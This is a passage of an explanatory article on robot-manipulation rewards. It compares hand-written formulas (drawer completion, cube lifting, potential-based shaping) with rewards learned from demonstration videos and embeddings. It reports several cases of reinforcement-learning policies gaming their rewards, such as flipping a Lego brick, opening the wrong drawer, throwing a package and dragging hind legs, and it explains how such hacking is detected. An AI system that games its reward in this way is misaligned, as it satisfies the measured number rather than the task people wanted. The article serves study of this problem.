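# Learned visual rewards versus hand-engineered rewards for robot manipulation, and how policies game an imperfect embedding

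## How a robot is given a reward

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects, such as grasping, stacking, opening and folding them. Reinforcement learning is one way to teach a robot such a task. The robot attempts the task thousands of times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's behavior to increase that number. An engineer can write the reward as a formula over measured quantities such as an object's position. Alternatively, a neural network trained on videos of robots or people at work can compute the reward from camera images. The algorithm tries to increase the reward even when it doesn't reflect success at the task, so a flaw in the reward can lead to a flaw in the robot's behavior.

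*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm the instruction "open the middle drawer", first in a physics simulator and then on real hardware. The cabinet's upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.

### Practicing and copying

A policy is a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In the drawer task, the policy takes in two camera views and readings from the arm, and outputs a short burst of movement. A rollout is one recorded attempt from start to finish. A drawer rollout lasts 300 simulator steps, during which the policy makes 75 decisions.

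Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a rollout. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) write this total as the sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues use γ = 0.999, so a reward of 1 at the last of the 75 decisions adds about 0.93 to the total.

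The algorithm is not given the correct action. It uses only the rewards, making actions that led to high totals more likely. If the whole reward arrives at the end, it is hard to work out which of the 75 decisions led to it, a difficulty called credit assignment. This is one reason the method needs so much practice. A single training run in the drawer experiments takes 5,040 rollouts.

Behavior cloning needs no reward. A person demonstrates the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and a network learns to predict the demonstrated action from what the robot sensed at that moment. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, credits the method with avoiding both reward design and trial and error. Demonstrations also capture things that are hard to put into a formula, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

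A policy trained to imitate demonstrations can run into trouble when the robot acts on its own. If the gripper ends up a centimeter to the left of every position in the demonstrations, the policy has no example to follow, so its next action is slightly worse and leaves the gripper in an even less familiar position. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between the demonstrations and what the robot encounters covariate shift. A policy that practices gets feedback on its own mistakes and can end up better than its teacher.

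Supervised learning and reinforcement learning combine well. Luo and colleagues began with a policy trained only by supervised learning, which opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of 512 simulated rollouts. Reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the drawer's measured opening then raised the success rate by 13.9 percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

### A formula over the drawer's opening

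A hand-engineered reward is a formula or test that a person writes over measured quantities. The simplest version for opening a drawer gives 1 if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, meaning one given only on success. It is easy to write but hard to learn from. An attempt that nearly hooks the handle gets the same 0 as one that hits the table, so the robot has almost no guidance before its first success, as *Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes of real-world manipulation.

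A dense reward also gives the policy credit for progress during the rollout. Luo and colleagues define completion as the drawer's opening divided by 54 mm, limited to between 0 and 1, so a drawer 27 mm open has a completion of 0.5. In one version of their reward, the policy receives the final completion once, at the end of the rollout. In the dense version, it receives the change in completion since the previous decision at every decision. If the drawer moves from closed to 27 mm and then to 54 mm, the policy receives 0.5 each time. If the drawer slides back, the policy loses the reward it had gained. Before discounting, the rewards add up to final completion minus initial completion, so repeatedly opening and shutting the drawer gives no extra reward.

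Even this dense reward is zero until the drawer moves, and a policy early in training may never touch the handle. Engineers therefore add terms that reward approaching the handle. *ManiSkill* (2021), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, uses a three-stage reward for its drawers. The first stage rewards the robot for bringing the gripper close to the handle, the second rewards it for how far the drawer has opened, and the third penalizes it if the drawer is still moving.

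Such formulas can become long, and someone has to choose every weight and cutoff in them. The code for one drawer reward in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) combines the gripper's distance from the handle, its rotation, the placement of the two fingers above and below the handle, the drawer's opening and a penalty for large actions. It then adds bonuses as the drawer passes three thresholds, and a correction under the comment "prevent bad style in opening drawer".

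All of these formulas depend on the drawer's position. A simulator provides it exactly, but on a real cabinet it has to be measured. To get such measurements, earlier researchers installed thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect the state of a door (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*). A new task may need a new set of instruments.

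### A comparison between images

A learned visual reward is one that a trained neural network computes from the robot's camera images. The most direct kind compares the current image with a photograph of the finished task. The closer the two images are, the higher the reward.

Comparing the two images pixel by pixel works badly because a shadow or a shift of the arm can change more pixels than the drawer does. So the network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare images by distance. The example here uses embeddings of three invented numbers to show the arithmetic, but real ones often have hundreds.

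| Camera image | Embedding | Distance to goal image | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle drawer closed | (0, 0, 1) | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| Middle drawer half open | (2, 2, 1) | 2.24 | −2.24 |
| Middle drawer open (the goal) | (4, 3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. For the closed drawer, that gives √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. The reward here is minus the distance, so it rises from −5 to 0 as the drawer opens, without anyone measuring the drawer. This is called an embedding-distance reward. No number in the list stands for how far the middle drawer is open. Whether the distance tracks the drawer, the position of the arm or something else that varied in the training videos depends on how the network learned to place images.

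A learned reward, like a hand-written formula, can be given throughout a task or only at the end. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of scoring robot behavior, describes VIP, which learns from videos of people and gives a reward for every frame, and LIV, which accepts a goal in words as well as a goal image. RoboCLIP compares a whole rollout with a single demonstration video and gives one reward at the end.

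Luo and colleagues use LIV to compare the last camera image with the written instruction. They take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction), and rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.2 becomes a reward of 0.6.

Other learned rewards don't use a goal image. Singh and colleagues train a classifier on example images of finished and unfinished work and use the logarithm of its estimated probability of success as the reward. A vision-language reward model takes a video and a written instruction and scores progress or success. In the *CriticHack* experiments, one such model, Robometer, takes eight frames of a drawer rollout and the instruction "open the middle drawer" and outputs a probability that the task succeeded. Another, RoboReward-8B, grades the rollout from 1 to 5.

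Luo and colleagues leave all these networks unchanged while the policy trains, so each is a frozen reward. In Singh and colleagues' method, the robot instead periodically shows a person an image from its own practice, asks whether the task is done, and retrains the classifier on the answer.

### Inferring what a demonstrator wanted

An older way to get a reward from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. A typical algorithm writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the drawer's opening and the gripper's distance from the handle. It guesses the weights, trains a policy on the resulting reward, compares that policy with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights until the two match. However,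 many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. Less trivially, a hundred demonstrations of opening the middle drawer fit "open any drawer" as well as they fit "open the middle drawer". *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that finds a policy that performs close to the expert under the expert's true reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The proof assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If no feature records which drawer moved, the guarantee does not cover choosing the right drawer.

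An embedding-distance reward is a shortcut to the same end. It relies on the assumption that getting closer to the demonstrator's images, as measured by the network, amounts to doing what the demonstrator intended.

### When the number and the task come apart

Researchers need a separate standard to judge a reward. A ground-truth reward provides one, using simulator state or a dedicated sensor, as in the completion formula for the middle drawer. Its definition can still miss unwanted behavior. A rollout that opens the middle drawer 54 mm but drags the upper drawer along with it passes the success test, so Luo and colleagues also count rollouts that move the upper drawer more than 20 mm.

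A false positive is a failed attempt that the reward scores as a success or as strong progress. *RoboReward* (2026) gives an example from a task where the robot had to pull a drawer open. The robot missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robots, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another rollout, the robot opened the drawer and the same model gave it 2 out of 5, a false negative. Both errors hurt training. A false negative weakens the signal, while a false positive rewards the policy for failing. Because the algorithm steers the policy toward high scores, a false positive that is rare at first may become common.

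Some false positives earn more reward than partial progress on the requested task. Suppose the image of the cabinet with the upper drawer pulled out and the middle one shut has the embedding (3, 3, 2) in the toy example. Its distance from the goal image is 1.41, so its reward is −1.41, which is higher than the reward for the half-open middle drawer. Performing the requested action on an object that the instruction did not name is a wrong-object failure.

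Reward hacking means raising the computed reward without achieving the intended task. It involves no intent on the policy's part and has been documented in a number of cases. *SOLE-R1* (2026) identifies it by comparing the success that the reward model estimates during training with the true success. If estimated success is high and true success is low, the policy is hacking the reward. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from, which calls for a different fix.

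### Three positions

Researchers disagree about where the reward should come from. Some write it by hand, which requires engineering and sensors but produces a reward whose every term a person can inspect. Others learn it from demonstrations of the task, sometimes from just one. *RARM* (2026) scores the robot's progress by comparing its camera images with a single reference demonstration. The most recent approach is to train one general reward model on a large amount of robot video and describe the task to it in a sentence, so that a new task doesn't require a new reward. Wan and colleagues see a trade-off across these approaches, in which the scores that are easiest and quickest to obtain tend to have the least evidence that a high score means a finished task.

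Four questions divide the positions:

- Which reward trains the better policy, when ground truth does the judging?
- How does a policy exploit an embedding, and what does it end up doing instead of the task?
- Do accuracy tests catch the weakness beforehand? The usual test runs the reward on recorded successes and failures and checks that the successes score higher. Wan and colleagues found that researchers rarely report both this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy for the same reward.
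- Can the reward be repaired once someone has found the exploit, or does the policy just find the next one?

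## The case for hand-engineered rewards

When a policy trained on a hand-written reward misbehaves, an engineer can find the term that encouraged the behavior, change it and train again. A reward network has no equivalent term to edit. The engineer can also test the code before any training, for example by setting the middle drawer to 27 mm in the simulator and confirming that the completion formula returns 0.5. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that large reward models need a lot of compute in simulators that train thousands of robots in parallel, while reward code needs little.

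Simulation also removes the problem of measurement. In the SAPIEN *Basic Manipulation* tutorial, one line of code fetches a cube's exact pose, and another adds 100 to the reward once the cube is more than 4 cm above the table.

### Reach, grasp and lift

Picking up a cube is a standard exercise. In robosuite, a library of simulated manipulation tasks, the dense reward for it is the sum of three terms computed at every step.

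| Term | Value | What raises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 0 to 1 | The gripper gets closer to the cube |
| Grasping | 0 or 0.25 | The gripper holds the cube |
| Lifting | 0 or 1 | The cube is off the table |

The most a step can earn is 2.25, which the code rescales to 1. Before rescaling, a robot that grips the cube without lifting it earns at most 1.25 per step, or 1,250 over the default 1,000 steps. A robot that lifts the cube and holds it up can earn nearly 2,250 over the same steps, so stopping at the grip is never the best option.

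MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* documents a longer version of the same reward. Its reaching term is 1.5 × (1 − tanh(d/0.1)), where d is the distance in meters from the gripper to the cube and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The term is about 0.007 at 30 cm, 0.36 at 10 cm and 1.20 at 2 cm, so most of the gain comes in the last 10 cm. The lifting term adds 30 if the cube is more than 4 cm up and the gripper is within 5 cm of it. The second condition excludes a cube that the arm has knocked into the air. Further terms reward carrying the cube to a target position, with a bonus weighted at 200 near the end. Penalties on jerky or fast movement start at a weight of 0.0001 and rise to 0.1 after 10,000 training steps, so they barely restrict early exploration.

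Someone had to choose all six positive weights and all seven distances. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) cites a finding that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and that 89% report ending up with suboptimal ones.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The reaching and grasping terms reward intermediate steps. Hovering beside a cube is not the goal, but a policy that has learned to hover will learn to lift sooner. Adding such terms is called reward shaping, and doing it carelessly can change which behavior earns the most reward. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

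Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a small example. A bicycle stands on a line of four positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and moving from the last position to the goal gives 100. To encourage forward steps, an engineer can either add a bonus of 3 for each one or use a method called a potential.

| Reward | One step forward | One step back | Forward, then back |
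| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus of 3 for forward steps | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| With a potential that rises by 3 per position | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Each round trip earns a reward of 1 with the bonus, so rocking back and forth forever earns more than riding to the goal. The potential leaves the original penalty for a round trip unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed why this works in general. The engineer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a guess at how promising that state is. A move from s to s′ then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The first step of a rollout adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Over the whole rollout, every potential cancels this way except the first and the last. If the engineer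 sets the potential to 0 wherever a rollout ends, the additions total −Φ(s₀). That total depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount and the best policy is still the best.

Φ can be any function. A bad guess may slow learning, but it can't make the wrong behavior optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the engineer can assume more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial value estimates already include Φ. Experience can therefore overwrite the hint that Φ provides.

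Neither of the cube rewards has this form, because both reward the gripper at every step for its position. An engineer could convert MotrixLab's reaching term by using 1.5 × (1 − tanh(d/0.1)) as the potential. The robot would then gain by approaching the cube, lose about the same amount by retreating, and gain nothing by waiting. But the guarantee covers only the best possible policy, and training may stop well short of that. It also assumes that the original reward, without the hints, describes the task correctly.

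### The flipped brick

Policies hack hand-engineered rewards too. A well-known case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017), in which a DeepMind team trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The policy learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, so the team added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingertips close to the first brick and 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, and kept the reward of 1 for the finished stack.

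When the team added only a grasping stage to the reward, the policy learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reaching stage sped this up, but the policy did not get past grasping. It learned the full task only after the team added reward terms that rose smoothly as the gripper neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second.

Along the way, Popov and colleagues ran into three unexpected failures. One policy gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The third flipped the brick over, which was enough to collect the reward because the code measured the brick's height from the wrong point. The team had justified the 3 cm test by saying that such a height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

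Google DeepMind's 2020 post *Specification gaming* made the brick-flipping case famous, describing the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply under the LessWrong copy corrects this description. The robot got a fixed reward once the bottom face was above 3 cm, which matches the stages in the original paper. Flipping the brick therefore earned the full grasping reward in one easy move, and raising it higher would not have increased that reward.

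In principle, potential-based shaping would have dealt with two of the three failures. Holding the brick would have earned nothing after the first moment, and stacking would have remained the best policy even if the potential were measured from the wrong point.

Both sides can use this case. Popov and colleagues could say exactly what had gone wrong, and the remedy was to measure from a different point. Defenders of hand-engineered rewards claim this as an advantage. But the mistake came to light only after a policy was trained, even though the formula had just a few terms and the paper had ten authors. Being able to read a reward makes it easier to repair but doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a flaw before training.

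In the same paper, the team also helped a policy that was getting no reward by changing where practice began instead of adding reward terms. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful stacking motion, produced by a controller they had already trained. Sometimes the brick was already in the gripper or nearly in place. With these starts, a reward of 1 for stacked bricks was enough for the policy to learn the whole task in 1 million steps, less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots.

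### A success test and no hints

*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea on a far larger scale. Its benchmark is a board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 20 assembly tasks, such as inserting pegs, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and threading nuts onto bolts. Some parts are only 4 mm across, and some fit with no clearance.

The reward is 1 when a part comes within 1 mm of its fully assembled pose and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for large actions, fast joints and high torque. The attempt ends once the robot receives the 1. The formula does not measure progress. In *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation using Simulated Locomotion Demonstrations*, Kilinc, Hu and Montana (2019) argued for this kind of reward because dense rewards limit the method to tasks where an engineer can express the relevant knowledge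 as a formula, while a success test carries over to many tasks. Zhang and colleagues use the same test for nuts, gears and pegs.

The policy gets help from its starting states. The team stored a large collection of them, with parts lying loose on the table, held in the gripper, close to their sockets or partly assembled. The training program keeps a running success rate p for each start and picks it with a probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) plus a small constant. The square root is 0.5 for a start that the policy solves half the time, 0.3 at a success rate of 90% and about 0.1 at 99%. Training therefore concentrates on starts that the policy solves sometimes but not reliably, and harder starts move into that range as the policy improves.

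The policy controls a simulated Franka arm and takes in the shapes of the part, its socket and the robot as point clouds. In the main comparison, 64,000 simulated arms practiced in parallel for 25,000 rounds of 32 steps each, or about 51 billion steps. This amounts to 65 years of robot time, and the run took 410 GPU-hours. At this scale, compute is a strong argument for hand-engineered rewards. A reward network that needed one millisecond per step would add about 14,000 GPU-hours. Scoring only the last image of each attempt would avoid most of that, but a distance check takes almost no compute even when it runs at every step.

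Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with two common shaping terms added, one for bringing the gripper close to the part and one for aligning the part with its target orientation. They trained both a single policy for all 20 tasks and a separate policy for each.

| Reward | One policy for all 20 tasks | 20 separate policies, average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success test only | 98.2% | 81.4% |
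| Success test plus two shaping terms | 17.8% | 78.3% |

With the success test alone, the separate policies averaged about 96% on 17 tasks. They almost never succeeded (0.3% at most) on the other three, threading the 4 mm nut and inserting the thinnest peg and rod, because the arm could not reliably pick up such small parts. With the shaping terms, the separate policies reached at least 45% on every task. The shaping terms therefore worked as engineers expect when each part had its own policy, but they failed badly when one policy had to learn every part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terms favored different partial solutions for different shapes. With the success test alone, a shared policy overcame the three failures, since skills learned on larger parts could carry over to the small ones.

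This comparison covers only one pair of shaping terms, each at a fixed weight of 0.01 and neither in the potential-based form. The gap also shrinks with more practice. With 256,000 simulated arms, the shared policy reached 97.4% when trained on the success test alone and 77.4% with the shaping terms.

The team then trained policies on several parts at once and rewarded them only when every part was in place. With ten parts and no set order, the policy finished 84% of attempts. It sometimes brought a USB connector within reach, inserted a rod, and then came back for the connector. On single parts, it dropped a peg it held by the middle and picked it up again near one end. It also turned the 4 mm nut by repeatedly tapping one side. On the *AlphaNIST* project page, the team suggests that engineers should "stop telling the robot how we think the task should be done".

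This method still depends on human judgment, now in the choice of starting states, the definition of an assembled part and the accuracy of the simulator instead of in the formula. A policy can also exploit flaws in the simulated physics, so Zhang and colleagues hold the arm to its real speed and torque limits to rule out motions that no real arm could make. They have tested the policies only in simulation, not yet on a physical board.

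### Reward code from language models

If choosing the reward terms is the slow part, a language model can do it. *Eureka* (2023) established this approach with GPT-4, which writes several candidate reward functions. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and GPT-4 revises the best candidate using statistics on how each term behaved during training. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac set and on 15 of 20 in the Dexterity set. Many bore little resemblance to the human versions.

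Statistics don't show how the robot got its result. Lee and colleagues ran this method on a simulated humanoid with an instruction to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The policy threw the package, which met the goal and passed the success check. A bare success test would also miss this, which suggests that such tests suit assembly, where the part's final position is nearly the whole task, better than jobs where it matters how the robot does the work.

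Their own method adds video feedback. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes one reward term for each. After training, it receives videos of the policy, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 with a written reason, and rewrites the terms behind recurring failures. On 12 tabletop tasks from the *ManiSkill* benchmark, the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time. Both this method and *Eureka*'s clearly beat the benchmark's human-written rewards, and only the method with video solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger.

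Sadikoglu and colleagues (October 2026) store every reward program in a tree with its policy and notes on the video, so that the language model can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. They tested the method on walking and running robots, where it is easy to see when a policy earns reward without moving as intended. For example, a four-legged robot can earn a high reward for trotting by pulling itself forward with its front legs and dragging its hind legs. Their method scored 86.8% on a measure of trotting, against 79.6% for *Eureka*. On a sideways crab walk, however, an older method called Text2Reward scored 65% against their 48%. People who compared videos had a modest preference for the new method's policies, choosing them in 51% to 63% of pairs.

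In both of these newer methods, a vision-language model judges the videos, so the process again includes a learned score. That score has much less influence than it would as the reward. In Lee and colleagues' tabletop runs, the judge chooses among four candidates in each of five rounds, 20 in all. The policy never trains on the judge's score, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's errors over millions of practice steps. The judge can still approve a bad reward, but a person can check the reward's code.

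### Measuring the world outside a simulator

All of this code relies on knowing where things are, which on a real robot can require the accelerometers, motion capture and thermal cameras mentioned earlier. Ordinary cameras can be enough if the objects have distinctive colors. The Max Planck Society runs a cube-lifting task on real robots with a 6.5 cm cube that has a different color on each side so that the cameras can track it. A cruder method counts colored pixels. If a red block belongs in a blue tray, the code counts the red pixels inside the tray's outline and gives a reward of 1 when there are enough. This takes an afternoon to set up, but it fails when the lighting changes or someone wearing red reaches into the tray.

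One objection is that the robot needs new equipment for each task. Singh and colleagues add that a robot working in an ordinary home or office will have no such equipment. In 2017, Popov and colleagues conceded that finding the position of their Lego bricks on a real table would take extra equipment.

A policy needs a reward only during training, so it can train in a simulator with a hand-engineered reward and then run on the robot without one. In a common recipe described in a Stanford lecture (2026), a teacher policy first trains in simulation with access to almost all of the simulator's information, such as contacts and friction. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the readings a real robot would have. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects this general approach to win, with researchers rebuilding real scenes in a conventional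 physics simulator, training there by reinforcement learning and returning the policy to the robot. Vedder's reason is that robot models trained by imitation are still unreliable, and people can't keep supplying corrections for every new task.

The case for hand-engineered rewards is weakest where nobody can say which quantity to measure. Singh and colleagues trained a real robot arm to drape a cloth over a box. Their baseline reward used only the arm's position, which the robot always knows, and increased as the arm neared the correct final position. The arm learned to reach that position, but the cloth did not end up over the box. A formula for a well-draped cloth would have to describe its folds and edges, which Singh and colleagues call extremely difficult to do by hand. Three of the four rewards they learned from camera images led to policies that draped the cloth.

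## The case for rewards learned from demonstration videos

A person can show many results in seconds that an engineer can't easily put into a formula, such as a draped cloth or a poured drink. A sensor hidden in a door can detect that it has opened. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016) point out in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* that measuring a pour would be complicated, and that the equipment would change how the scene looks. They propose to define the task by about a dozen videos of it and compute the reward from those.

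The videos can be phone recordings of a person's hands. Behavior cloning can't use these directly because they contain no motor commands, but a reward only has to score what the camera records, and the robot learns how to move through practice. Several videos also provide more information than a photograph of the finished task. For example, a single photograph of an open door doesn't show that the door's position matters and its color doesn't.

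A scale under the glass can measure how much liquid the robot has poured, and Google researchers later used one to evaluate a pouring robot. But the weight stays at zero while the robot is still approaching, as does a reward based on how far the drawer has opened.

### Eleven videos of pouring

Sermanet and colleagues filmed 11 pours for training. They passed every frame through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. They kept the activations of its middle and upper layers, about 1.45 million numbers per frame, and did not retrain the network on pouring.

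An algorithm then cuts each video into steps without human labels, though a person chooses the number of steps. It tries the possible cuts and keeps the one that leaves the frames within each segment most alike, as measured by the standard deviation of their features. Suppose a single feature takes the values 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 9 over six frames. Cutting after the third frame gives an average standard deviation of 0.47, and cutting after the second gives 1.46, so the algorithm cuts after the third.

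For each step, the researchers trained a linear classifier that scores how much a new frame resembles that step. They added the scores into one reward, doubling the weight from each step to the next:

R = Σ Rᵢ · 2^(i−1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here Rᵢ is the score for step i and n is the number of steps. The sum leaves out the first step because it is the starting scene. With three steps, the second has weight 2 and the third has weight 4. The last weight is always larger than all the earlier ones together, so if the classifiers are right, the robot earns more reward in the final step than it could by lingering in an earlier one.

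The method drastically simplifies inverse reinforcement learning. Its simplest version treats each feature as independent of the others and of time, fits a bell curve to each feature across the demonstrations, and uses the log-probability of a new frame as the reward. Such a crude model has little capacity to overfit, which helps with only 11 videos.

The reward relies on the ImageNet features, which stay fairly stable under changes of light and angle, and on the classifiers to select the features that distinguish one step from another. This was enough for the reward to work on doors of a different color and on doors without a handle, even though the training never explicitly specified what to ignore.

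To measure accuracy, a person marked the steps in test videos, and the researchers computed the overlap between those marks and the classifiers' output. For example, if the person marks frames 11 to 30 and the classifier marks frames 21 to 40, they agree on 10 of the 30 frames that either one marked, an overlap of 33%.

| Task | Number of steps | Overlap, linear classifier | Overlap, random guessing |
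| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a door | 2 | 75.0% | 33.6% |
| Opening a door | 3 | 53.6% | 25.5% |
| Pouring | 2 | 69.2% | 31.1% |
| Pouring | 3 | 49.6% | 25.1% |

The classifiers did about twice as well as guessing, but with three steps they overlapped with the human marks only about half the time. The automatic cutting was part of the problem. On the pouring videos, its two-step cuts overlapped with a person's by 91.6%, compared with 65.9% for random cuts placed in the right order. With three steps, the figures were 58.8% and 52.9%. The algorithm cuts where the picture changes most, and with two steps the cut usually fell when the glass was about half full, which has no special meaning in the task.

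Sermanet and colleagues say it is unclear how accurate such a reward has to be. Their door reward was accurate enough that a real arm learned to open a door about as quickly with it as with a reward from a motion sensor on the handle. They did not train a robot on the pouring reward, and one test video shows why that might have been hard. The reward stayed flat while a somewhat transparent liquid filled the glass, and the researchers suspect the liquid looked too much like the glass. In another test video, the reward was already high while the glass was empty.

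### Two views of the same moment

The next method changed the features themselves. For *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) filmed each action with two phones at once. The person doing the task recorded one view, and a second person moved around with the other phone.

Training uses three frames at a time. The anchor is a frame from one phone, the positive is the frame that the other phone recorded at the same instant, and the negative comes from a different moment in the same recording. Training adjusts the embedding f until

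‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

If the squared distance is 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, the rule fails because 0.5 plus the margin of 0.2 is 0.7, which is more than 0.6. Training then pulls the positive closer and pushes the negative away.

The anchor and the positive often look very different because the angle, scale, background and blur have all changed. The anchor and the negative can look almost identical, except that the bottle has tilted a little further or the cup is a little fuller. To satisfy the rule, the network has to discard what differs between the two phones' views and keep what changes over time, and it learns to do this without labels.

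The researchers tested the embedding on videos of people pouring into clear cups. For each frame, they found the frame in another video with the closest embedding and checked whether the two frames agreed on five attributes. Both embeddings in the table started from ImageNet training, but only the second was also trained on the two-phone videos.

| Attribute | Error, ImageNet features | Error, two-view embedding | Error, random frame |
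| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand touches the container | 47.4% | 7.8% | 49.9% |
| Container is within pouring distance | 45.2% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| Tilt of the container (four angles) | 71.8% | 34.8% | 74.5% |
| Liquid is flowing | 48.8% | 22.7% | 49.2% |
| Cup contains liquid | 49.2% | 31.5% | 48.4% |

Choosing a frame by its ImageNet features was almost no better than choosing one at random. Similar features had been good enough for a step reward a year earlier, probably because a trained classifier selected the useful ones, whereas a plain distance uses them all. The two-view embedding was much better, but it captured the position of the hand far more reliably than whether there was liquid in the cup, even though the purpose of pouring is to fill the cup.

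For the robot experiment, Sermanet and colleagues trained the embedding on about an hour of video, in three 20-minute parts. In the first, people poured. In the second, they handled cups and bottles in other ways, such as moving them or tipping them over. In the third, robot arms handled cups in similar settings, so that the embedding could relate a gripper to a hand. The training data therefore included plenty of behavior other than successful pouring.

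The reward compares the robot with a single video of a person pouring, frame by frame. If v is the embedding of the demonstration at time t and w is the embedding of the robot's camera image at the same time, then

R = −α‖w − v‖² − β√(γ + ‖w − v‖²)

where α and β are weights chosen by trial and γ is a small constant, unrelated to the discount factor. The squared term dominates when the robot is far from the demonstration and produces large corrections early in training. Close to the demonstration, the squared term flattens out and the square-root term takes over, which keeps the reward sensitive to small errors.

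A seven-jointed KUKA arm then practiced pouring orange beads from one cup into another, starting from random motion with extra exploration at the wrist. It made 10 attempts per round, and a scale weighed the beads in the receiving cup, up to a maximum of 189 grams. At first the arm missed the cup and spilled most of the beads. After 10 rounds, or 100 attempts, it poured successfully and consistently. With a different demonstration video, it needed 20 rounds.

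The researchers repeated the experiment with three other embeddings: plain ImageNet features, a version of their own method trained on one camera view at a time, and an earlier method that learns whether frames are in the right order. The robot failed to learn the task with any of them, even though the last two had trained on the same recordings as the two-view embedding. The researchers concluded that this task required the second view. The experiment supports that conclusion, although it covers one task, one arm and four training runs per embedding.

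When the reward depends on following a video frame by frame, a robot that pours well but starts a second late loses reward, and it can never earn more by working faster than the person did. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) tried this tracking reward on simulated pushing and drawer tasks, with human videos made to resemble the robot's scene. The policies still learned poorly, which the researchers attributed to slight differences in starting position, image cropping or speed. Sermanet and colleagues also acknowledge that two-view video is scarce and that they had to train a separate network for each task.

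### Aligning videos of different lengths

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) removed both the second camera and the frame-by-frame schedule. They used temporal cycle-consistency, a method that Dwibedi and colleagues had published in 2019 for aligning videos of the same action. It works as follows:

1. Take two videos of the task and turn every frame into an embedding.
2. Pick a frame from the first video, say frame t.
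3. Find the closest point in the second video, as an average of its frames that gives nearby frames most of the weight.
4. From that point, go back to the first video in the same way and compute the average frame number reached, μ.
5. The loss is (μ − t)², which is zero if the trip ends where it began.

Suppose one video has three frames with embeddings 0, 3 and 6, for a drawer that is closed, half open and open. A slower demonstrator's video has five frames with embeddings 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6. A trip from frame 1 of the first video goes to the two closed-drawer frames of the second and returns to frame 1, so the loss is almost zero despite the difference in speed. If the network gave every frame the same embedding, every trip would return to the average frame number, which is 2, and the loss for frame 1 would be (2 − 1)² = 1. The network can lower the loss only by encoding something that progresses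 in the same order in both videos.

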